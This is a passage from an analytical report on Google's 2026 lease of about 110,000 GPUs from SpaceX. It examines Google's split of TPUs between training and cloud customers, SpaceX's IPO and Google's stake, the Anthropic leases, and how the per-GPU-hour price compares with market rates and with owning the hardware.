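TPU sales may have mattered more by the autumn. Alphabet's inventory grew by $10.9 billion between the end of 2025 and September 2026. Kurian told investors in October that all of the TPU-related inventory was for contracts that customers had already signed, according to 网易. Alphabet's capital expenditure over those nine months was $132 billion. If servers accounted for about 60% of it, as they did in the first two quarters, Alphabet spent at most $79 billion on servers for itself, and the growth in inventory was about a seventh of that. The inventory figure probably overstates the number of TPUs held for customers,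 because it includes unassembled components and products unrelated to AI. Still, Google was setting aside a noticeable amount of hardware for other companies while it rented from SpaceX.

Selling TPUs can also help Google get more of them later. Pichai said in April that selling hardware gave Google economies of scale and helped it invest in the next generation. A company that orders more chips can spread design costs over more units and may get better terms from suppliers. Selling TPUs in 2026 could therefore leave Google with less compute that year but more in 2028.

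### Why Nvidia GPUs can stand in

The allocation view holds only if GPUs can do some of the work that TPUs do. They can, because a trained model consists of parameters and instructions for combining them, and neither is tied to one kind of chip. Software translates the instructions into steps for a particular chip. According to Pichai, Google's software supports JAX and PyTorch, two widely used toolkits for writing neural networks, as well as vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving finished models. This lets customers move work between GPUs and TPUs.

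Moving a model to a different kind of chip still takes time and money. Engineers have to rewrite the special routines for the calculations that the model repeats most often. They also have to find a new way to split a large model across many chips, since GPUs and TPUs differ in how much memory they have and how they connect to other chips. The two can also produce slightly different rounding errors, so someone has to check that the answers have not become worse. A company does most of this work once for each model and type of chip, and the expense is small for a model that handles billions of requests. Google was already serving Gemini on GPUs before SpaceX's chips arrived, so it had done much of this work, although a new model such as Argon would have required some of it again.

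Some customers need GPUs. Many companies have built their software on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and would have to rewrite parts of it to use TPUs. Google Cloud rents out several generations of Nvidia GPUs, mostly to customers like these. This is a problem for the allocation view, because if the very large customers Pichai mentioned in July wanted Nvidia chips, Google would have needed more GPUs even if it had idle TPUs. The deal would then be weak evidence of how Google divides its TPUs. But Google also named Gemini Enterprise, which supports the allocation view because customers of that product don't choose the chip.

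Serving is also much easier than training to move to a distant data center. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same calculation and exchange results at least every few seconds. The chips need very fast connections and are normally all of the same type. Google's Virgo network can link a million chips across several data centers, but adding Nvidia GPUs in another company's buildings to a TPU training run would be very difficult. In serving, users' requests are independent, so a group of GPUs in Memphis can answer its share without exchanging data with Google's other machines. Even if Google needed more computing power mainly for training, it would make sense to send serving work to SpaceX and do the training in its own data centers.

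### How a rented GPU can free a TPU

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Google owns 1,000 TPUs and uses 500 for training and 500 for serving. Demand then grows until serving needs 600. Assume a GPU serves as many requests as a TPU. Google has three simple options.

| Google's response | TPUs for training | TPUs for serving | Rented GPUs for serving | Unmet demand, in TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
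| Turn customers away | 500 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Take TPUs from training | 400 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Rent GPUs | 500 | 500 | 100 | 0 |

If Google would otherwise have taken TPUs from training, renting leaves it with 100 more TPUs for training. It would then be fair to say that SpaceX is helping Google train Gemini, even though the rented GPUs don't train anything. But if Google would otherwise have turned customers away, renting doesn't affect training, and only Cloud and its customers benefit.

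The effect of the deal depends on what Google would have done without it. Pichai's order of priority suggests that Google would have protected training and turned customers away. If so, Google's statement that it rented the GPUs for Gemini Enterprise is accurate, and Gemini Enterprise needed them because Google had reserved so many TPUs for DeepMind. Google's account and the allocation view would then describe the same decision. In practice, Google would probably have turned away some customers and also delayed some experiments, because losing very large customers would have put it under pressure.

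Google probably gets more out of the rented GPUs by using them to serve models than it would by training on them. Researchers compared TPUs and GPUs using Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model than Gemini 4 that Google lets anyone download. Fine-tuning the model, or training it further on a narrower set of examples, was 1.61 times as fast on TPUs and cost less than half as much. The two systems handled nearly the same volume of work when serving the finished model. If the same ratios held chip for chip in Google's data centers, using 100 rented GPUs for serving would free 100 TPUs, which could do as much training as 161 GPUs. The exact figure would differ for Gemini 4, which is larger and runs on newer chips, but serving would still be the better use as long as TPUs have a bigger advantage in training than in serving.

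The exchange is less direct with the eighth generation of TPUs because Google designed TPU 8i for inference. Moving serving work off these chips would not give DeepMind good training chips. Ironwood and older TPUs can do both jobs, and they probably still made up most of the fleet in mid-2026. In new buildings, Google can install more TPU 8t training chips if SpaceX's GPUs handle part of the serving.

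### Whether Google could not or chose not to

Google has not said that the rented GPUs train Gemini, even when Sandler raised the subject in July. GPUs in a separate data center could contribute to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that score well. Producing the attempts is inference, which developers can run on different chips from the rest of the training. Google could use SpaceX's GPUs for this, but there is no evidence that it does.

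The more serious objection is that Google can't get as many TPUs as it wants. It designs the chips but depends on other companies to make them, and those companies have limited supplies of advanced packaging and memory. If Google had already bought every TPU its suppliers could deliver in 2026, renting finished GPUs was one of the few ways to get more compute that year. This would explain why Google had too little compute overall, but not why Cloud was the part that ran short, which still follows from Pichai's order of priority.

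Google could have kept more of its TPUs for itself in October 2025, when it agreed to supply Anthropic, but it had little reason then to expect that it would need them so badly. By June 2026, keeping the chips would have meant breaking its contract with one of its largest customers. DeepMind's share was the main thing Google could still change. Cutting that share would also have hurt Google, since customers were asking for more compute largely because they wanted Google's models, and Pichai had said that Google needed a larger model to stay competitive.

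Records of how Google used its chips and buildings in the summer of 2026 would settle much of this. If finished TPUs sat idle for lack of electricity or floor space, selling fewer TPUs would not have helped Google serve its customers, and only a different split of computing power between training and Cloud would have. If powered buildings were short of chips, Google could have installed the TPUs that it sold or set aside for buyers. It would also help to know how DeepMind's share of compute changed as the shortage grew worse. A fall would mean that Google had already moved what it could to Cloud before it turned to SpaceX, while a rise would be strong evidence for the allocation view.

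Alphabet doesn't publish these figures, but its actions next year will provide some evidence. In October it said it would use more compute from other companies in the fourth quarter, according to 网易. It also expects to make most of its deliveries of already-sold TPU systems in 2027. If Google is still renting from SpaceX while it ships those systems, it will be hard to argue that it rents because it has no chips, though it might still lack the power and buildings to run them.

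## The financial view: SpaceX needed tenants and Google owns part of SpaceX

Google signed the contract a week before SpaceX's shares began trading, and it already owned more than 4% of the company. Some commentators therefore explain the deal by how it helped SpaceX's initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares to the public.

Saleem wrote in *SpaceX Locks Google Into A $920 Million-Per-Month Compute Deal After Anthropic* that SpaceX was renting out idle equipment "all in a bid to improve its IPO-related prospects". Sean Cray, a senior analyst at the credit-rating agency Moody's, made the milder argument to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, that renting brings in money immediately from data centers SpaceX has already built and gives investors another reason to see it as more than a rocket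 maker. Renting also gives the AI business a way to make a profit even if Grok never catches up with its rivals.

These arguments are about SpaceX's motives. Some also suspect that Google had an interest in helping, because it owns part of SpaceX and gains if the lease makes SpaceX more valuable. Critics call such deals circular because the customer appears independent but may get back part of what it pays through its shares. Basenor's *Google's $94B SpaceX Stake*, a post on a vendor's blog, calls Google's position as both customer and shareholder "financial entanglement", but doesn't show that it influenced the contract. SpaceX could have wanted a famous tenant for its listing even if Google only wanted the chips.

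### Spare capacity at Colossus

In its May prospectus, SpaceX said that its contract with Anthropic let it "monetize unused compute capacity", as quoted in *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). By June 3, SpaceX had changed the phrase to "monetize a portion of the compute capacity" in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The change removed the admission that expensive hardware stood idle, which would be awkward to tell investors while asking them to fund more of it. But SpaceX also wrote that it could supply Anthropic and still meet the training and inference needs of its own models, so it was still saying that it had more capacity than Grok required.

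It is unclear how much computing capacity SpaceX had to spare. Saleem wrote that xAI was "barely using any compute capacity" but gave no figure, and SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II at the time. The speed of the handover to Anthropic is better evidence. SpaceX signed in May and expected to charge the full fee from July, so it planned to transfer about 325,000 GPUs in roughly two months. At Colossus 1's ratio of power to processors, those GPUs would need about 440 megawatts, more than 40% of the 1 gigawatt SpaceX had at the end of March.

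SpaceX added 0.4 gigawatts between March and June, nearly as much as Anthropic took, so Grok could have finished the spring with about as much compute as it had at the start. SpaceX evidently has compute to spare, but much of it may have been new equipment that Grok didn't yet need, so 40% of the fleet wasn't necessarily idle in March.

The idle-capacity argument fits Google's contract less well. SpaceX was still connecting Google's GPUs over the summer and had until September 30 to finish, so most of them can't have been sitting idle in June. SpaceX may have ordered them for Grok and then realized it could do without them, or it may have been building for tenants from the start.

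Colossus 1 has a mixture of Nvidia's H100, H200 and GB200 chips, which may explain why xAI gave up that site in particular. According to what Saleem called "anecdotal chatter", xAI could not train Grok effectively there and moved training to Colossus II. This is technically plausible because the chips in a large training run have to keep pace with one another, so the fastest can lose much of their advantage. Engineers can give slower chips less work, but this takes effort and makes the run harder to manage.

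Serving a finished model doesn't have this problem, so a site that is bad for training can still be valuable to a tenant that wants it for inference. Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote in May that Anthropic would use Colossus for inference. This is consistent with the story but doesn't confirm it, since Anthropic needed inference capacity regardless of the site's condition. Saleem's article presents Google as another tenant of Colossus 1, but The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, like iAfrica, reports that Anthropic has full access to that site. If xAI's trouble with mixed chips led to a lease, it was probably Anthropic's, not Google's.

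### The Anthropic agreement

SpaceX and Anthropic announced their agreement on May 6, and SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in its prospectus. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX connected the capacity. The 35 months at the full fee come to $43.75 billion, and the two reduced months add to that, which is why Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) rounded the total up.

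Reports differ on how many GPUs Anthropic got for this. AESOP Academy (2026) gives an estimated 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts, which describes Colossus 1 alone. SpaceX's June amendment gives approximately 325,000 GPUs "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II". The $1.25 billion monthly fee covers both sites, so the larger number is the right one to compare it with. Saleem pairs the fee with 220,000 GPUs, which makes the price per GPU look almost 50% higher than it was.

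Under the June amendment, either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice, but only after an initial three months. Anthropic therefore committed to about six months when it signed, and Musk called the arrangement a 180-day lease. He also wrote on X that "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*).

If Musk is right, the financial view needs some qualification. To impress investors alone, SpaceX would have asked its tenant for a long, firm commitment. It gave up that security for the right to take the GPUs back, which suggests it still thought Grok might need them. The day after Musk's post, the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements. Cape Fear Advisors reports that SpaceX also used the short term to its advantage here, citing the 90-day exit to justify keeping the agreements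 out of its public filings. The prospectus did disclose the monthly fee.

Anthropic has since rented much more. Its own prospectus, published in October, shows payments of up to $120.5 billion through 2029 and about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to 杨's article based on Bloomberg's reporting, *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*. Anthropic can give notice on one of its two agreements with SpaceX from January 2027 and on the other from March, so it could leave completely by the end of May.

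This expansion is some of the best evidence that SpaceX did not have to look hard for tenants. Within five months of the first contract, its largest customer had agreed to pay two and a half times as much per month. SpaceX may well have had more compute than Grok needed in the spring, but by the autumn it was renting out far more than that surplus.

### What the contracts did for the listing

SpaceX had a strong reason to want this revenue before it sold shares. According to The Next Web, it hoped to raise about $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion. That valuation was about 94 times its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. The AI segment, to which SpaceX attributed most of its future market, lost about $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, and another $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

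The combined fees from the Google and Anthropic contracts, about $26 billion a year, were larger than SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025. Adding them to that revenue lowers SpaceX's price from 94 to about 39 times annual sales. Google's contract alone was worth $11 billion a year, or 59% of 2025 revenue. Anthropic's fee of $3.75 billion a quarter was already more than the AI segment's first-quarter loss. SpaceX had to pay for most of the chips and buildings with or without a tenant, so much of the rent would reduce that loss.

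The contracts also supported SpaceX's presentation of itself as largely an AI business. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* found that AI-related terms made up 47% of the prospectus's language about business segments, and that AI accounted for 93% of the $28.5 trillion market SpaceX hoped to address. Grok's results gave little support to these ambitions. Morningstar argued that if Grok were SpaceX's main competitive advantage, Anthropic would be the company least likely to rent the servers behind it. It concluded that the data centers were a valuable business in their own right.

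When Google signed on June 5, SpaceX could say that a second large AI developer had reached the same conclusion, and SpaceX became less dependent on Anthropic. CGTN (2026) reported that the deal would "bolster SpaceX's finances ahead of its IPO", but Google's full payments would not begin until almost four months after the listing, so the immediate financial benefit was a better forecast.

There is little sign that this forecast changed the terms of the share sale. SpaceX already expected to sell 555.6 million shares at $135 each, for $75 billion, in the amendment it filed on June 3, two days before the Google contract. According to Shopifreaks' *Google discloses a $94.1B stake in SpaceX* (2026), it listed at the same price on June 12 and raised $86.2 billion. The additional $11.2 billion matches the value of the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy at that price.

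The claim that Google's signature raised the offering price doesn't fit the dates. The contract may still have helped the offering by making buyers more willing to pay $135 or by encouraging the banks to use their option. Investors may also have expected such a contract, since SpaceX had said in its June 3 amendment that it planned more of them.

Later trading shows that investors considered SpaceX's spending as well as the rental income. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) reported that, around SpaceX's second-quarter results, analysts raised their forecasts of its 2026 AI revenue by 25% and of its AI capital expenditure by 39%. The shares fell 14% because of the heavy spending.

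### Google's stake

Google invested $900 million in SpaceX in 2015, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The fund manager Fidelity joined the same funding round, which valued SpaceX at $10 billion. Osipov reports that a Google executive, Donald Harrison, has served on SpaceX's board since then. Google invested eleven years before the computing contract, so it can't have done so with the contract in mind, but Harrison's seat means the two companies knew each other well when they negotiated.

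At the end of June 2026, Alphabet held 551.2 million SpaceX shares. At the listing price of $135, they were worth $74.4 billion, or about 4.25% of a company valued at $1.75 trillion. Tolomia (2026) and Shopifreaks put the stake at roughly 6%, which seems to be out of date. Google owned 6.11% at the end of 2025, but SpaceX then issued new shares to buy xAI, which reduced Google's stake to about 5% by Bloomberg's estimate. The public offering reduced it again.

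The value of the stake has moved a great deal since the listing:

| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price | Value of Alphabet's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Listing, June 12 | $135.00 | $74.4 billion |
| June 30 | $170.86 | $94.2 billion |
| August, when The Express Tribune valued the holding | about $141 | $77.9 billion |

Alphabet has to include changes in the value of equity holdings such as its SpaceX stake in its profits, even when it sells nothing. It booked a gain of about $99 billion on these holdings in the second quarter and a net loss of $8.66 billion in the third. *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* (Wheatley, 2026) mentions both figures in its account of the third quarter, but the gain is from the second. Both figures include Alphabet's stakes in other companies, such as Anthropic, so neither measures SpaceX alone.

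Google also couldn't sell its SpaceX shares right after the listing. According to Tolomia, $80 billion of the stock was under short-term selling restrictions at the end of June, and the remaining $14.1 billion was under restrictions that last through the third quarter of 2027. A jump in the share price during the first weeks of trading would have improved Alphabet's reported profit, but Google needed the shares to hold their value for months to turn that gain into cash.

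### How much of the rent could return to Google

Google's stake in SpaceX makes it possible to test the circularity charge with arithmetic. Google could recover part of its rent through its share of SpaceX's profits, or it could gain if SpaceX's stock price rises. These gains overlap, because investors pay more for a company when they expect higher profits, so it is best to calculate them separately.

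The first calculation is

money returned per dollar of rent = Google's stake × SpaceX's profit margin on the rent

Google's 4.25% stake would entitle it to 4.25 cents of each dollar it pays SpaceX if SpaceX had no costs, and about 2 cents if SpaceX had a profit margin of 50%. Google is therefore at least 95 cents worse off for every dollar it pays. The other shareholders get nearly all of the benefit, so no company would rent computers it didn't need on those terms.

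The share price could matter more, because investors may value a contract at many times its annual profit. For Google to recover its entire payment this way,

required rise in SpaceX's value = Google's payment ÷ Google's stake

| What Google pays | Most it could recover from SpaceX's profits | Rise in SpaceX's value that would cover the payment | Rise per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.76 billion (three months) | $0.12 billion | $65 billion, or 3.7% | $5 |
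| $5.52 billion (six months) | $0.23 billion | $130 billion, or 7.4% | $10 |
| $30.36 billion (full term) | $1.29 billion | $714 billion, or 41% | $55 |

The six-month row shows the minimum commitment under the more natural reading of the contract. SpaceX's shares would have to rise 7.4% above the listing price for Google's gain to cover that commitment, which is not much for a newly listed company. By June 30 they had risen 27%, giving Google a paper gain of almost $20 billion, more than three times the commitment. By August the gain had shrunk to about $3.5 billion, less than the commitment.

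It is harder to tell how much of any rise came from Google's contract. For the contract to add $130 billion to SpaceX's value, investors would have to value it at about twelve times its annual rent. This is possible for a company trading at 94 times its revenue, especially if investors believed the headlines about a $30 billion deal and expected more tenants to follow. But investors who noticed that Google could leave after about six months would have valued it much lower. The share price alone can't show how much the contract added, because much larger movements have had nothing to do with Google. The 14% fall in August would have taken more than $10 billion off the value of Google's holding, even at the listing price.

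However, a weaker version of the charge requires a smaller gain than the table shows, because Google got 110,000 GPUs for its money and its shares need to make up only for whatever it overpaid. If it paid 10% more than the chips were worth to it, the excess over six months would be about $500 million, which a rise of $1 per share would cover. The stake is far too small to explain why Google would rent computing power it had no use for, but it could easily have made Google less concerned about the exact price, or more willing to sign before June 12 instead of after.

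The timing may also have helped Google. SpaceX wanted to announce a second tenant before its listing, and a buyer who knows the seller has a deadline can ask for better terms. Google's right to cancel if the GPUs arrived late is consistent with that kind of bargaining. So even if the deal was connected to the listing, Google wasn't necessarily doing SpaceX a favor.

The main reply to the circularity charge is that Google needed compute before the deal. Alphabet warned of tight supply in October 2025 and told investors in April 2026 that the shortage was costing it cloud revenue. Anthropic, which is not known to own SpaceX shares, signed a similar contract a month before Google did and then enlarged it. Google would therefore probably have wanted these GPUs even without its stake in SpaceX. This evidence doesn't show that it would have chosen the same supplier in the same week, so the financial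 view is still a plausible explanation for those choices.

### SpaceX's results since the listing

SpaceX's third-quarter results show how much its AI business now depends on rent. Gerut reported that SpaceX had net income of $4.4 billion on revenue of $14.6 billion, after a net loss of $541 million in the second quarter. The AI segment, which SpaceX now calls Super Intelligence, brought in $7.56 billion and overtook Starlink in revenue.

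SpaceX did not report its lease revenue separately. According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), SpaceX divided the AI segment's revenue into $538 million of advertising and $7.02 billion of "solutions and infrastructure", which includes rented compute, Grok subscriptions and the coding business Cursor.

SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue to an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). That is about $5.0 billion, or two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue. It is $1.3 billion more than three months of the fee Anthropic agreed to in May, so Anthropic had probably already started paying for additional capacity.

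Google paid much less. Besides Anthropic, only one customer, probably a group of American government agencies, accounted for more than 10% of SpaceX's revenue in the quarter, so Google's reduced fee must have been below $1.46 billion. A quarter at the full rate would be $2.76 billion. If Anthropic and Google were the only significant tenants, leases made up between 67% and 86% of AI revenue.

Anthropic also supplied most of the revenue from the new cloud agreements in the previous quarter. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) put that revenue at $1.6 billion. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* put Customer B's share of total revenue at 19.5%, or about $1.5 billion, which leaves almost nothing for Google. The AI segment still lost $1.26 billion that quarter and made its first profit in the next one. Without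 Anthropic's $5 billion in the second of those quarters, the segment would almost certainly have made another large loss, since SpaceX would still have had to pay for the data centers.

Anthropic has so far helped SpaceX's finances far more than Google has, but SpaceX is counting on both. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in August that cloud contracts and the purchase of Cursor could bring annualized revenue to $100 billion by December, according to Fortune. Google's fee is $11 billion a year and Anthropic's is about $37 billion at the December rate, so the two tenants would provide almost half of that target.

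Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that customers could leave if cheaper capacity became available. He also asked whether renting out compute was a one-off or a permanent part of SpaceX's business. Craig Moffett, an analyst at the research firm MoffettNathanson, argues that the AI boom ultimately needs paying customers outside the technology industry. SpaceX's two known large tenants are both AI developers.

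SpaceX is building as if the demand will last. It spent $16.4 billion on AI infrastructure in the third quarter, more than twice what the segment earned, partly to prepare capacity for outside customers. In June it was looking for tenants for equipment that Grok didn't need, and now it has to keep them. Both Google and Anthropic could leave by the end of May 2027.

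## What the price shows about time and money

Google's stake in SpaceX could have made it less careful about the price, so the stake matters most if Google overpaid. The price is also evidence about Google's explanation for the deal, because a company that needs chips within four months will pay more than one that can wait for its next data center.

### The price per GPU-hour

Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, or about $8,360 for each. An average month has 730 hours, which gives the price of one GPU for one hour (a GPU-hour):

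$920,000,000 ÷ 110,000 ÷ 730 ≈ $11.46 per GPU-hour

robonomics rounds this to $11.50. Google pays for every hour, including those when the chips are idle. If its GPUs did useful work 80% of the time, each working hour would cost $14.32.

Anthropic's May contract, at $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 GPUs, comes to $5.27 per GPU-hour. The website Live in the Future calculated $7.78 because it counted only the GPUs in Colossus 1, and it compared the deal to panic-buying. Based on all 325,000 GPUs, Google agreed to pay 2.2 times as much per GPU as Anthropic had a month earlier.

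### Why Google pays more than Anthropic

Both fees include CPUs and other supporting equipment, so that equipment probably doesn't explain the difference. The length of the commitment doesn't explain it either, because each tenant was bound for about six months when it signed.

The most likely reason is that Google is getting newer chips. Nvidia's H100 and H200 belong to its Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 to the faster Blackwell generation. GB200 and GB300 systems combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia CPUs. robonomics assumed that Anthropic had rented 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s at Colossus 1, plus 95,000 GB200s or GB300s at Colossus II. About 60% of Anthropic's GPUs would then be Hoppers. Google's are probably all Blackwells if they are at Colossus II.

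Market prices for the older chips give a rough idea of how much this matters. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. At that rate, Anthropic's 200,000 Hoppers would account for $343 million of its monthly fee. The remaining $907 million would pay for 125,000 Blackwells at $9.94 per GPU-hour, and Google's price would be only 15% higher than that.

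Hopper prices later rose. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an October price of $2.74, based on actual transactions. Using that price for the Hoppers leaves $9.31 for each Blackwell, and Google's premium becomes 23%. On these assumptions, the difference in chips explains between two-thirds and three-quarters of the gap. The result depends heavily on robonomics's guess at the mix of chips. SpaceX also priced Anthropic's chips as a package, so nobody agreed to either figure as a price.

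Google pays a high price per GPU, but it may still be getting more computing per dollar than Anthropic. In May, SemiAnalysis reported that the best GB300 setup produced about 17 times as much output per GPU as the best H100 setup when both used the same number format. Google's price is about five times the March price of an H100. The 17-fold figure compares highly tuned systems, so Google's actual advantage may be much smaller.

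What counts as a GPU may also cause confusion, because a GB200 "superchip" contains two. robonomics compares Google's price with $9.08 an hour for a GB200 superchip from the cloud provider Spheron, but if that rate covers the whole superchip, it is only $4.54 per GPU. Google's price per GPU would also fall by half if SpaceX had counted superchips, but that seems unlikely because SpaceX wrote "NVIDIA GPUs" in its summaries of both contracts.

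Some analysts compare the contracts by electrical power, which partly corrects for chip generation because newer GPUs draw more. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300 GPUs. At that ratio, Google's GPUs need about 230 megawatts, compared with 150 at the Colossus 1 ratio, so Google pays about $48 billion a year per gigawatt. robonomics estimates that Anthropic pays $25 billion, about half as much. But *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, found that Anthropic paid three times what other providers charged per megawatt and Google paid four times. By those figures, Google paid about a third more than Anthropic.

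Google's price is 15% to 23% higher than Anthropic's. Anthropic may have got a better price because it signed a month earlier in a rising market, or because it took three times as many GPUs. Google's stake in SpaceX could also explain some of the difference. If the whole premium were a favor to SpaceX, it would have cost Google between $700 million and $1 billion over six months, and a $2 rise in SpaceX's share price would add enough to the value of Google's stake to cover that.

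### Market prices for the same chips

Google's price is harder to compare with the rest of the market, because market prices changed so much in 2026. The investor Tunguz reported in late April that a B200 cost $4.95 an hour on the Ornn Compute Price Index, up from $2.31 in early March. Google signed less than six weeks later at more than twice the April price.

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists the prices that cloud companies post on their websites. In early November, the median price of a B300 was $9.32 on demand (without a commitment) and $5.02 for customers who reserved it for a period. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied market price of $10.85 for a B300 on November 28. A week earlier, it was about $11.51, almost exactly what Google pays.

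| Date in 2026 | GPU | Kind of price | Price per GPU-hour | Google's premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | B200 | Ornn index | $4.95 | 131% |
| About June | GB200 | CoreWeave's list price, from robonomics | $10.50 | 9% |
| Early November | B200 | Median posted price, on demand | $7.99 | 43% |
| Early November | B300 | Median posted price, on demand | $9.32 | 23% |
| Early November | B300 | Median posted price, reserved | $5.02 | 128% |
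| November 28 | B300 | Implied market price | $10.85 | 6% |

The prices in the table were calculated by different methods, so they don't show a reliable trend from April to November. They suggest, however, that Google paid somewhat more than the going rate for short rentals and more than twice the rate for customers who commit. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who track hundreds of GPU rentals a year, also judged in July that Google's price was above on-demand and short-term market prices.

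Posted prices probably make Google's deal look better than it was. EconoTimes found a median advertised price of $3.53 for an H100 in October, when the transaction index was $2.74, 22% lower. The same discount would bring the on-demand B300 price down to about $7.25. List prices also apply to only a small part of the business. If CoreWeave and similar companies rented out all their capacity at $10.50 per GPU-hour, they would earn about $44 billion a year per gigawatt. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues' comparison implies that they earn closer to $12 billion, because most of their customers have long contracts.

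Large customers normally expect a discount, but according to the price lists, Google paid more per chip to rent 110,000 GPUs than a small company would pay to rent eight. The small company's price is of limited use to Google because nobody was offering 110,000 GPUs on demand. SemiAnalysis found in the spring that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, and that customers had already booked everything due to come online before August or September. Some were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for B200s that Amazon could take back at any time. Google's price of $11.46 an hour, for newer or similar chips with a guaranteed delivery date, looks less extravagant by comparison.

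Google also fixed a price in June for chips it would mostly use from October. Prices had doubled in six weeks, so it had some reason to expect to pay more if it waited. But the contract gives Google little protection against further increases, since SpaceX can also end the deal in 2027 and ask for a higher fee.

### What a short contract costs

Companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, often called neoclouds, usually borrow to buy their chips. Lenders want a customer committed for several years, and the largest clusters typically go to AI developers on four- or five-year contracts. A neocloud can't easily finance 110,000 GPUs for a customer who may leave after six months.

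Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had never seen a deal so large and so short, and called it "effectively a 3-month deal with automatic renewal". Google's first commitment was actually about six months, with three-month periods after that. They argued that SpaceX could offer such terms because it did not need a long contract to pay for the chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could have done the same but had better uses for their own capacity. SpaceX therefore had very little competition for a customer like Google, and could base its price on what the chips were worth to the tenant rather than on its costs plus a margin.

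The hourly price doesn't reflect the value of Google's right to leave. If Google could have reserved 110,000 B300s for the same 33 months at Sarı's median of $5.02 an hour, it would have been committed to paying $403 million a month, or $13.3 billion in total. At SpaceX's higher price, Google reaches that total after about 14 months. If it leaves sooner, it will have spent less than it would have under the fixed contract.

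This comparison favors the short contract if Google needs the chips only for a short time. With the long contract, Google would still have 110,000 GPUs to use or rent out after the fourteenth month. It would also have had to find a supplier able to deliver by the autumn. A company that expected to need the chips until 2029 would have had good reason to wait a few months for the cheaper contract. The price Google accepted therefore fits its description of the deal as a bridge better than the 2029 end date does.

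### Renting compared with owning

The estimated cost of building and running an equivalent data center depends on three assumptions. First, construction costs $50 billion per gigawatt, the figure *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) used for SpaceX's planned sites. This calculation assumes that figure covers chips, buildings and power equipment. Second, a gigawatt supports 480,000 GB300 GPUs, which follows from SemiAnalysis's figure for 50 megawatts. Each GPU then costs about $104,200, including its share of the buildings and power equipment, and 110,000 of them cost $11.5 billion. Third, each GPU costs $500 a month to run. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would take about $120 of that, leaving the rest for staff, repairs and insurance.

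break-even period = $104,200 ÷ ($8,360 − $500) ≈ 13 months

Google starts paying the full fee in October 2026, and by November 2027 it will have paid SpaceX as much as it would have cost to build and run the same capacity. Counting interest would move that date back by about a month. If Google stays until June 2029, it will pay $30.4 billion, compared with about $13.3 billion to build and run the same capacity itself, and it will own no hardware at the end.

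A lower construction cost makes renting look worse. robonomics cites an estimate by the investment firm ARK that SpaceX spent $29 billion per gigawatt, which would shorten the break-even period to less than eight months. capefearadvisors puts the cost of the first gigawatt at about $20 billion, but counts only spending since the start of 2025, after xAI had built the first part of Colossus. Google might also build more cheaply with TPUs than with Nvidia's chips.

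In August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that rents of $30 million to $50 million per megawatt would pay back SpaceX's investment in less than a year. But their own figures imply a payback period of 12 to 20 months, before running costs. SpaceX would still recover its money unusually fast, and renting for more than a year or so is expensive for Google.

The 13-month figure leaves out the data center's value after it has paid for itself, though Google would go on using it. The next table counts 60% of the $104,200 as servers, in line with Alphabet's own spending, and spreads the other 40% over 20 years. The table excludes interest and profit.

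| Years the servers last | Monthly cost of owning, per GPU | Cost per GPU-hour | SpaceX's price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2,410 | $3.30 | 3.5 |
| 4 | $1,980 | $2.71 | 4.2 |
| 6 | $1,540 | $2.11 | 5.4 |

Financial analysts used to criticize companies that assumed a six-year useful life for their chips, because they expected new chips to make old ones nearly worthless. The shortage has weakened that objection. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 rentals at the price they had agreed to two or three years earlier, some through 2028. Ordinary rental prices also suggest that the cost of ownership is low. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues used $3 per GPU-hour as a conservative rate for GB300s and put the typical gross margin for renting out bare GPUs at about 30%, which implies a cost of about $2.10 per GPU-hour.

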